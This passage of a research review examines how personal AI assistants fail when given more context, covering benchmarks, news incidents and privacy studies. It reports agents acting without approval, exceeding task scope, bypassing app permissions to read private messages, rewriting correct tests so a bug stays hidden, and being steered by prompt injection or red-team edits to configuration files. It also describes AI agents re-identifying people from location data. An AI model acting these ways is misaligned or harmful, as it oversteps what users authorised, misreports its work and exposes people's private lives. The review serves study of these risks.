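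None of these studies let a model act. U-SafeBench includes shopping requests written for agents, but it scores only the text of the reply. A missing fact could do more harm when an assistant acts. People can notice that advice doesn't suit them before they follow it, while someone with a nut allergy whose assistant has already ordered dinner may not notice the nuts until the food arrives. But the studies deliberately used questions where personal circumstances determined the right answer, which is probably not true of most of an assistant's errands.

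### Agents that act anyway

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues studied actions directly, using a benchmark of 69 tasks from the everyday work of running software and servers, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The system the agent worked on and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Five combinations of coding agent and model attempted the tasks without approval prompts, though they could still stop and ask.

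| What changed in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Share of those runs in which it did the right thing and nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Action, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Possible damage, from contained to widespread | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The agents became only a little more cautious as the instructions became vaguer, and the possible damage made almost no difference. They had information about that damage, which should have made them require more certainty before acting, but they mostly went ahead anyway. This failing is different from a wrong guess, and a longer record of the user's habits would not obviously change it.

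The error rates for vague targets are better evidence for more context. When the target was vaguest, the agents changed the wrong thing in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 9.6% when the instruction identified it exactly. The user's recent activity might well reveal which file or server they mean, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that human operators would use their knowledge of the organisation to work it out. However, the agents in the study used what they could find nearby to pick a plausible target, then acted on it.

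The results also suggest that perfect knowledge of the target would prevent roughly two in five of these errors. Across all the instructions, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in about 37% of runs, compared with 23% when the instruction identified the target exactly. Among only the runs in which the agents acted, the drop was proportionally larger, from about 57% to 32%, because they acted slightly more often when the target was identified exactly.

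An assistant would identify the target less reliably from a calendar or mailbox than from an instruction that names it, so the real benefit would probably be smaller than estimated. The estimate also depends on the benchmark's even mix of clear and vague instructions. People who give vague instructions more than half the time would gain more from an assistant that knew them well.

Some of the remaining errors were related to the systems the agents were changing. The agents exceeded the intended scope in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks that altered shared infrastructure, such as a website's traffic routing or capacity, and in 14% to 38% of runs on other tasks, such as closing a ticket or clearing a cache. The agents needed to understand what else depended on a shared setting, which they usually couldn't learn from a user's messages or location.

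The agents also differed greatly in how often they asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in 38% or 45% of runs, depending on the software around it, while DeepSeek-v4 asked one in 1.7%. Both had the same instructions, so the choice of model can matter a good deal even when the context is identical.

### When nobody has just asked for anything

Scheduled tasks can also lead to harm, because the user may not be around when the assistant acts. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied a simulated personal assistant modelled on OpenClaw, an agent that users customise by editing text files. These files describe the agent's personality, its user and the tasks it should check on at regular intervals. A language model repeatedly edited the files, looking for set-ups that seemed harmless but led the assistant to do something harmful. The language model was not allowed to request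 the harm directly or use tricks such as planted instructions.

The search succeeded for 39.2% of 1,590 harmful actions. In one case, it gave the assistant a principle of "Digital Hygiene" that discouraged asking for confirmation, and scheduled a regular clean-up of the workplace messaging app Slack. The assistant then deleted messages en masse. The success rate reflects up to 125 attempts per action, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would run into such problems. Some harmful actions were also hard to elicit. For example, the search never got the assistant to delete the wrong calendar event.

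Nöther and colleagues observed that scheduled runs were more likely to end in harm than direct requests, and that the assistant was generally reluctant to contact the user during scheduled runs. They don't give separate rates of harm for scheduled runs and direct requests. In 68.7% of the successful cases, the search had changed the file containing the schedule, but this could partly reflect how often it edited that file. Their observation about scheduled runs fits Biéchy and colleagues' finding that agents opened private accounts more often when the user was away.

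More context might have helped the assistant see that people still needed the Slack messages. It could also have asked the user, but the set-up discouraged that. An assistant that was still encouraged to tidy up and still reluctant to ask might have used the extra context to find more messages to delete.

Other failures had more than one cause. In some runs, unclear instructions led the assistant to message the wrong person. It then sent many follow-up emails, behaviour the researchers describe as "panic". If the assistant had known the user's contacts better, it could have avoided the first message and the follow-ups. A limit on how many emails it could send unsupervised would have reduced the harm even if it had still messaged the wrong person.

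### Muse's unwanted messages

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse was sending one employee regular messages about fishing weather and tides when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were someone else's. Others heard about childcare requests they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed.

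Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, or content the model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Muse malfunctioned whether it invented them or took them from another customer's account, though the latter would also have exposed that customer's finances. Neither explanation involves a wrong guess about what the employee wanted. With access to his bank accounts, Muse might have detected that the numbers didn't match, but he had not asked for a balance at all, and Muse's record of their conversations should have been enough to show that.

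In another case, Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read Android notifications, which can include the text of incoming messages. Meta maintains that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

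Muse may well have been right that she wanted to reply to her sister. Its error was reading the message, and another data stream could only have given it more to read. Muse needed to know what limit she wanted to set, which a plain question during set-up could have established. Meta's default setting was arguably more to blame than any judgement Muse made.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes a similar case from September. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column. It offered to do the research and pointed out a message from his editor about a column for Monday. Aten remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages. The suggestion was a rather good guess about what a columnist with a deadline might want, but Muse made it by going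 beyond what he had authorised, so a more accurate model of Aten would not have prevented the harm.

These reports can't show how common such problems are, because Muse has had more than 10 million downloads and the employees were posting mostly in a group for reporting faults. Meta called the cases isolated. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, quotes Meta as adding that employees have different versions of Muse from the public. That might explain some of the strange messages, but it is a weaker defence of the access to Signal, because Reuters reproduced that access with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so through notifications on an Android phone and through screenshots and accessibility settings on an Apple laptop. Both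 times it bypassed the tool that Meta provides for connecting apps.

### Instinct's unapproved email

Instinct, an invite-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, can connect to a user's email, calendar, messages, location and screen. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton wrote that it had sent an "innocuous email" for her without checking first. She disconnected her email, explaining that one unauthorized action can eliminate trust.

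The source is an anonymous blog, but it quotes Stanton's own public post. She did not say that the email went to the wrong person or misrepresented her, so Instinct may have guessed correctly what she would want to write, but it did not have her approval. Reading her calendar or tracking her location would not have changed that. A standing instruction to show her every email before sending it would have let her approve or reject this one, if Instinct had followed it.

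Two other complaints about Instinct describe greater harm to users, though the evidence for them is weaker. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relies on users' posts on X. One user asked about the cancellation terms for a flight, and Instinct cancelled the flight. It reportedly did so while trying to display the terms, before it had shown what cancelling would cost. If so, it either misjudged what a step on the booking site would do or malfunctioned. The user had asked only about the terms, so the request was clear enough without more context, though a calendar full of plans at the destination might have made a more careful assistant hesitate.

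In the other case, a man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 cancellation fee after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. This is the incident where another stream is most likely to have helped. If he had other plans that evening, his calendar could have shown that he wouldn't want the table, but Direct Message News does not report whether he did. He could have avoided the fee, whatever was in his calendar, if Instinct had asked him before booking.

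## Harmful errors that more context causes

The estimate that an extra data stream might prevent a fifth of harmful errors excludes any new errors the stream could cause. An assistant that knows more about its user can apply an old preference too widely, let an irrelevant fact influence its actions, or trust a request it should have refused. It can also read text that an outsider planted. Most experiments on these problems add or remove memory rather than a live stream, but an assistant could make similar mistakes with anything it reads about its user.

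### When a preference becomes a rule

Suppose that a month before the stalled train, the user was late for lunch and told the assistant to "just say where I am". If the assistant had saved this as a general preference, it would have put Northfield in the message to Sam.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested how agents write and use such notes in *The Memory Trap* (2026). They gave several models 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with a line such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

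In a new session, the same model received its note and one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200, half from everyday life and half from coding, the details contained a reason to check with the user. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

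Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check before acting in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes came only from coding tasks, but the models skipped the check just as often on everyday tasks.

In one everyday task, the user asks the agent to cancel a woman's Wednesday care visit because her family will be there. The record shows that the carer gives her eye drops and that her son, who comes on Wednesdays, has no training on file. In ten runs without a note, Sonnet never simply cancelled the visit. Adding a note from one of the chores led it to cancel every time, even though it had read the same record.

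The note that the user objects to questions should have led the agent to raise c, the burden of answering one. With b = 1, doubling c from 0.5 to 1 lowers the action threshold from 0.83 to 0.67 when the loss from a mistake is 2, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 when the loss is 20. The agent should therefore ask noticeably less about minor matters and almost as often as before about serious ones.

### Errors in writing a note and in using it

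Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a memory can mislead an agent. The agent can write the note incorrectly, for example by recording permission to delete some old test results as permission to do anything. It can also misapply its memory to situations the memory doesn't cover. To separate these errors, the researchers gave some agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. The transcript preserves what the user said and when, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent uses it.

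Transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions to 10–60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes usually raised it further, to 1.1–4.3 times the rate for transcripts. The difference was largest when the task concerned a single item. When the agent had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts were about as dangerous as notes. Keeping an exact record therefore prevents only one of the two kinds of mistake.

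The table gives the share of runs with an unsafe action on the 100 everyday tasks where the agent should have checked with the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Newer models were less affected, and Fable 5, the strongest of the five, was hardly affected at all. For Opus 4.8, transcripts did as much damage as notes, so writing better notes would probably not help it much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still made it act unsafely more often.

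Checking the notes by eye wouldn't have solved the problem either, because notes that a judge rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest.

"You don't need to keep asking me" does sound like a general wish, so the agents may have been partly doing as they were told. A second version of the experiment addresses this objection fairly well. In that version, the user never waived confirmation and only said "you should prioritize speed here" when giving the chore. The word "here" limits the request, yet only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied it to that chore. Sonnet 4.6 then acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs.

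Agents also drew the wrong lessons from requests unrelated to permission. After users asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to prefer the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After users complained about feedback that had let errors through, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After ten coding sessions in which the right fix was to update an outdated test, Sonnet 5's notes led it to rewrite correct tests that had caught a bug. It hid the bug in 82% of runs, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts.

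These experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose it and scripted the conversations. They also loaded each note automatically, while a real assistant would have to find it among many others. Five of the six models came from one company.

Praise can strengthen an assistant's bad habits. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who approved of risky shortcuts and complained about safe but slower behaviour, and the agent's memory recorded both reactions. On tasks that required tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds. Without the feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The rates started high because the researchers had already put misleading entries in the memory. The extra rise with feedback is more relevant to ordinary users than the high starting rates,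 since users notice the time a shortcut saves long before its risks.

### Irrelevant facts that steer actions

A preference can also influence an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired harmless facts about a user's private life with 105 professional tasks in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who likes to skim novels. The agent should check the data thoroughly, but remembering this preference makes it more likely to choose a quick check.

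The researchers counted how many critical settings changed for the worse relative to a run without memory. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of these settings worsened when the memories suggested a trait such as impatience or thrift, compared with 5% to 12% when equally detailed memories suggested no such trait. Most of the harm therefore came from the content of the memories rather than the added text.

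Some of the effect came from shared words, as when a memory about travelling "economy" makes an agent choose a setting with the same name. To test this, the researchers gave each task memories written for a different task, and 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. At least in Llama 3.3, an open model, a description of the user also worked rather like an order from the user. The memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an outright instruction to be hasty or cheap, and reversing that shift restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

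These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. But many of the tools that agents use are vulnerable to this error. An automated scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 10% as having settings of this kind, such as whether a project is private or public. The researchers induced the error in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested, but in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

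Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, repeated the test with six models, three widely used memory systems and the personal agent OpenClaw. They write in their introduction that memory raised the rate of tool-call errors from 5.1% to over 50%, but their detailed results show a much smaller rise. Without memory, the six models made errors in 23% to 54% of cases, with an average of 39%. With memory, the average was between 61% and 76%, depending on the system. This increase of 22 to 38 percentage points is still large, but most of these models were already bad at choosing the settings without memory.

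An assistant can't avoid this problem by ignoring all personal traits. A thrifty user probably wants the cheaper train ticket but may not want the cheaper home insurance. The professional tasks in these tests were deliberately clear-cut, but most requests to a personal assistant involve both relevant and irrelevant preferences.

### Harmful requests that look innocent

Information about a user can also lead an assistant to answer dangerous questions it would otherwise refuse. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes a user whose past conversations mention hiking. An assistant with those conversations in memory interprets the user's dangerous question about fire as one about campfires and answers it, while the same model without the memory refuses.

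The PS-Bench benchmark gives the same harmful requests to agents with and without a memory of ordinary, truthful conversations. The requests fall into eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. Across five models and five memory systems, memory raised the rate of harmful answers by between 15.8% and 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to 26.8% of requests, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%.

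The amount of memory mattered less than its subject. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on one theme, such as money trouble or illness, and kept the requests unchanged. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme, and stayed level or fell for others. A user's money worries apparently made the model more likely to treat a request about financial crime as understandable.

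This complicates the finding that a few facts about vulnerable users made advice safer. That study used ordinary questions, and the facts gave the model reasons for caution. The requests in PS-Bench are already harmful, and the facts give the model excuses to comply. When the researchers reworded the requests to suit each user, the largest increase was for a character who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. The same personal history may therefore protect a user from careless advice but also make the assistant less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

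The user may want the answer that does harm, as in U-SafeBench. The agents in PS-Bench could only talk, and each request was a single message. An agent that can also act might do more damage, but PS-Bench doesn't test that.

### Text that outsiders can write

An assistant that reads a user's mail is exposed to prompt injection, in which other people write messages to manipulate the assistant. The phishing email that misled one General User Model was probably not even written for software. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion that fraudsters use on people.

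Data streams differ in how easily outsiders can write to them. Anyone with the user's address can send an email or a calendar invitation, and a shared document may have many authors. The screen displays all of these, along with web pages and notifications. A phone's location data contains no text from strangers, so it is one of the safer streams in this respect, though it may also be one of the most revealing.

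The risk grows with the amount of reading. If a share a of messages contains planted instructions and the assistant obeys a share s of those, the chance that it obeys at least one of n messages is

1 − (1 − as)ⁿ.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one message in 10,000 contains such an instruction and the assistant obeys one in ten of these instructions. If it opens five messages a day to carry out particular requests, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 2%. If it reads all 100 messages that arrive each day, the chance is about 31%.

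Attack success rates in tests are often above 10%. In *INFUSE* (2026), the average across a range of models was 19.6%. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, higher than for the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%) or the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%), so neither size nor age reliably predicted how vulnerable a model was. Email was one of the weaker channels for attacks in *LivePI* (2026), where 2% to 20% of email attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models was tested. Real attackers can choose their targets and try again, so these percentages don't directly measure the risk to each user.

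More context also makes a successful attack worse, because an assistant with access to more private information can leak more. Restricting it to read-only tools while it gathers context, as OpenAI does with dots, limits the immediate damage. But what it reads may stay in its memory and affect what it does later, when it has permission to act. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on risks that developers seldom measure, recommends keeping memory small and letting people review and revoke it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has established how common such failures are in deployed systems.

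OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be completely solved. The company advises people to give agents explicit instructions, not a broad request to review their email and take whatever action is needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. This sensible advice conflicts with the case for proactive assistants, whose appeal is that the user doesn't have to say what to look for.

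### Whether better selection would be enough

These failures may come from poor selection of context rather than from the context itself. An assistant could then store everything about its user and still behave well, as long as it used only what was relevant to the task. The PS-Bench results fit this view, since memories on unrelated themes did little harm.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested office assistants on a fixed set of requests after every 200 harmless interactions. It counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, assistants with memory systems that searched widely through past interactions rose to violations on roughly 30% to 50% of requests. With a system that kept only recent exchanges, the rate usually stayed between 10% and 20%. The study used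 requests chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so the trend is more informative than the rates.

Summarising made matters worse because it could combine facts that should have been kept separate. In one case, a system had read that one employee would get £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored these amounts as a range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000.

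MemGate, which Zhang and colleagues built, is a more direct test of the reply. Most memory systems turn the request and each stored memory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the memories whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. Similar subjects are easy to find this way, but a memory about the user's illness may resemble a work email about sick leave and still have no place in it. MemGate is a small neural network that looks at the request and a candidate memory together and gives each number in the memory's embedding a weight between 0 and 1. If q is the embedding of the request, v that of the memory and g the list of weights, the memory's new score is

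q · (v ⊙ g) / (‖q‖ ‖v ⊙ g‖),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The system then passes only the highest-scoring memories to the language model. The researchers trained MemGate on 1,640 invented examples, each with one memory that suited the request and one that didn't.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model, failed when it ran with OpenClaw's memory. Cross-domain leakage means that information from one part of the user's life affected an unrelated task.

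| Failure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | Does not apply | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Answering harmful requests | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Tool-call errors | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Agreeing too readily with the user | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |

Selection clearly caused most of the leakage. MemGate also undid most of the increase in harmful answers and about 60% of the increase in tool-call errors, but only about a quarter of the increase in undue agreement. It did much better on tool calls with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cutting errors from 77–91% to 26–29%, close to the 23% without memory. MemGate didn't make the memory less useful, as GPT-4o-mini's score on a test of recalling long conversations rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

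A better language model may reduce leakage as much as a filter does. GPT-5.1 leaked in only about 2% of cases without the MemGate filter, though memory still raised its tool-call error rate from 29% to between 37% and 49%.

Selection is harder when a user's personal life overlaps with the task. Dabas and colleagues tried a different filter, which removed every misleading memory from their own benchmark. They then tested it on 50 cases that mixed irrelevant memories with ones whose relevance took some thought to see. For example, a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is probably a vegetarian, which matters for planning meals. The filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, about one irrelevant memory gets through for every ten the search turns up, so the filter's task gets harder as the assistant's records grow.

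Some harmful memories are also relevant. A note that the user dislikes being asked for confirmation is relevant to almost any action, so a filter would probably keep it before a large payment. The agent must then judge how much weight to give the note, which is a different skill from finding it. Guo and colleagues tried to improve that judgement by keeping the memories and adding a reminder not to use personal information to excuse an unsafe request. The reminder cut harmful answers by about 27% on average, but in one of three memory systems it also lowered a score for using memories well from 30.0 to 24.4.

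Selecting only relevant text can prevent much of the harm that more context causes, but no selection method tested so far removes all of it. Selecting for relevance also would not protect against prompt injection, since a planted message can be relevant to the user's request.

### Fewer mistakes per action, more actions

A better-informed assistant can do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes, because its user may let it do more on its own. It also acts more often because better information raises its confidence above the action threshold in more cases. The following numbers are illustrative.

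Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests. It handles 200 without the user checking and makes a harmful error in 3% of them, or 6 errors. With more data, its error rate halves to 1.5%, but the user now lets it handle 700 requests alone, so it makes 10.5 errors. If the user had kept it to 200, the extra data would have cut the errors to 3. To make no more than 6 errors while handling 700 requests, it would need an error rate of about 0.86% or lower.

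This assumes the user catches every mistake in the remaining requests, but tired people approve many bad actions. The next table allows for missed mistakes and, for simplicity, uses the same error rate for checked and unchecked requests.

| Share of mistakes the user catches when checking | Errors, less-informed assistant | Errors, better-informed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10.5 |
| 77% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
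| 50% | 18 | 12.8 |
| 13.6% | 26.7 | 14.4 |

The bottom row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. A user who catches mistakes at that low rate would be much safer with the better-informed assistant, despite its wider autonomy, because their checks prevent so little harm. The less-informed assistant would be safer for a user who catches more than about 77% of mistakes.

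The general condition also has to allow for how bad the errors are. Let n be the number of actions that go ahead without an effective check, e the share of them that are harmful errors, and h the average harm of such an error. Let X be the harm that comes from the extra data itself, such as obeying a planted instruction, if e doesn't already include it. More sensing lowers total harm only if

n₂e₂h₂ + X < n₁e₁h₁,

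where 1 stands for before and 2 for after. If h stays the same and X is negligible, the error rate has to fall by a larger factor than the number of unchecked actions rises. In the original example, the error rate halved but the number of actions grew by a factor of 3.5.

The harm per error may well rise too, because people tend to delegate trivial tasks first. If the additional 500 requests include payments and messages to employers, h₂ could be several times h₁.

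A user might still accept more total harm for fewer interruptions. In the example with perfect checking, the better-informed assistant makes 4.5 more errors but interrupts the user with 500 fewer checks, or about 111 fewer for each extra error. That trade is worthwhile if a typical error means apologizing to a friend, but not if it means the manager finds out about the interview.

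## What the monitoring reveals beyond intent

Even an assistant that never made a mistake would collect a lot of information it didn't need. To estimate when the user on the stalled train will reach the restaurant, it needs only one reading of the phone's location. A location stream would also show that the user spent the whole afternoon in Northfield, and at one reading an hour it would produce 168 readings a week.

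The provider already knows whose phone it is. Someone who buys or steals the same records with the names removed has to identify the user first, which is fairly easy.

### Four places and times

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. The records located people only as precisely as the phone network's masts allowed. Making the records even coarser does little to hide people, because uniqueness falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Records ten times coarser therefore keep about 79% of the original uniqueness (10^−0.1).

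Critics objected that these datasets were too small, since more people should share any four points in a larger population. One estimate was that 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the method behind that estimate. From a sample of 200,000 people with two points each, the method predicted that 30% of people would be unique in a population of a million, but about 70% were. The paper's own model estimated that four points would make 93% of people unique in a population of 60 million. The paper derived a lower bound of only 22% for four points, but 87% for five.

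Naming a record's owner takes a further step after singling out the record. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm took two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, estimated where they lived, and looked up the addresses in a free directory. He named about 5% of the drivers. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) had AI agents attempt the same task. With the consent of 43 people in Switzerland, they simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents found the two places, turned them into addresses, and searched public registers and websites for someone who matched both addresses.

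The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were right. Those 18 were 42% of the participants, or 72% of the 25 whom the researchers could identify by hand. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. The participants may have been easier to find than most people, since 33 of them appeared by name on a company website. But the simulated traces contained little useful information beyond where people lived and worked, which almost any real location history would also reveal.

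### What the places mean

Once a location trace is linked to a named person, the places in it can reveal much more than an address. *On (The Lack Of) Location Privacy in Crowdsourcing Applications* (2019) examined data from volunteers who contribute location-tagged measurements. The researchers used the places two volunteers repeatedly reported from to infer that one belonged to the Church of Scientology and the other to a Masonic lodge. They confirmed both memberships online.

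*Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (2019), a study of public tweets with coordinates, verified 438 sensitive venues that people had tweeted from. Of these, 375 related to health, 51 to religion and 12 to sex. The researchers flagged 896 people based only on repeated or long visits, without relying on what the tweets said. This method filters out passers-by but doesn't show whether a regular visitor is a patient or a nurse.

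Software also labels some places much more accurately than others. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes a system by Krumm that sorted places into 14 categories, including places of worship, with 73% accuracy. Most of that accuracy came from home and work, which are easiest to recognise because people spend the most time there. A clinic or a mosque is harder to label from location data alone, though an assistant that can also read the user's calendar may find an appointment there.

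Photos, like the bookings in a mailbox, can reveal a location. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a craze in April 2025 in which people uploaded photos of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which identified the locations quickly and often correctly.

### What calendars and messages give away

According to Thees and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and they worked 240 times as fast as human investigators at about a hundredth of the cost.

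An assistant reads things that people never meant to publish. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what language models could infer from data on 465 people's phones. Their app collected calendar entries, contacts, the current location and ten photos. Two open language models searched this data for sensitive facts, and the app showed each person five conclusions. It correctly told one participant that they had struggled with ADHD and were taking Concerta.

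Participants rated 49% of the conclusions completely accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. Accuracy was higher when the model's reasoning mentioned calendar entries (59%) or telephone area codes (62%). Medical conditions accounted for 8.5% of all conclusions, religion for 4.5% and politics for 2.4%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because there is no chance rate to compare them with. Some conclusions were vague enough to fit many people, such as being a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Garfinkel's students made sense even of random answers, so some participants may have judged the conclusions generously. But the models had under three minutes per person and far less data than an assistant with access to a full mailbox. Radway and colleagues regard the models' accuracy as a lower bound for what a large company could achieve.

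Wrong conclusions can also do damage. The most common mistake was about income, often because the model based its estimates on what people's neighbours earn. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate.

Conversations with a chatbot may be even more revealing. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapted the General User Model to the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. It distinguishes memory, which holds what a user said, from inference, which goes beyond it. For example, if someone asks for help writing a sick leave request, a model can guess their rank at work and how they get on with their manager, even though they mentioned neither. Participants rated 77% of 215 such inferences as accurate. In one of the failures, the system took a detail from a job description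 that a participant had pasted in and assumed it was true of the participant.

Deleting the sensitive messages would therefore not remove all the sensitive information. The interview in Northfield might still be inferred from a train ticket, a free afternoon in the calendar and a request to polish a CV, none of which mentions it.

### Collecting more than the task needs

The problem lies in what an agent chooses to fetch as well as in what a stream contains. Agents often fetch too much, which researchers call over-acquisition. PrivacySkills found agents opening a private account when they could have asked the user. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured over-acquisition more broadly, using 1,182 invented cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education.

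In every case, a narrow request was enough to finish the task. For example, an agent that needs two laboratory results can request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and home address. Other cases test whether the agent will open a neighbouring file, load years of history when the user asked about today, or read a document marked confidential. A case counted against the agent only if it received out-of-scope data.

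All ten agents over-collected. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with out-of-scope data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% |

Across the ten agents, those that completed more tasks also tended to collect more than they needed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Counting only completed tasks hardly changes the over-collection rates, which then run from 8% to 54%, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise because weak agents fail before they fetch anything. Competence doesn't seem to require over-collection either, since GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected less than half as often. Training probably explains much of that difference. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently.

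Under the benchmark's strict definition, an item is necessary only if the agent can't finish the task correctly without it. Looking up a date of birth to confirm the patient's identity would therefore count as over-acquisition, even though a careful human assistant might well do the same. But that doesn't justify fetching a home address along with a blood sugar reading.

An agent can later disclose data that it fetched but didn't mention, because whatever it has read remains available when it answers the next question. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked each agent a further question after the task, with its tools switched off. The agents disclosed a sensitive fact in 17% to 58% of cases. Some of these disclosures followed no detected over-collection, but for Claude Sonnet 4, over-collection and disclosure occurred together in 46% of all cases.

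### Replies that hint

An assistant can also give away a secret without stating it. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel for a diabetic user's work trip. If it asks the company's travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave five current models the memories of invented users, including three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as pregnancy, Muslim faith or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. The researchers counted only cases in which the task did not depend on the trait. Another language model read each reply and guessed private facts about the sender.

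| Model | Trait stated | Trait guessed | Stated, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
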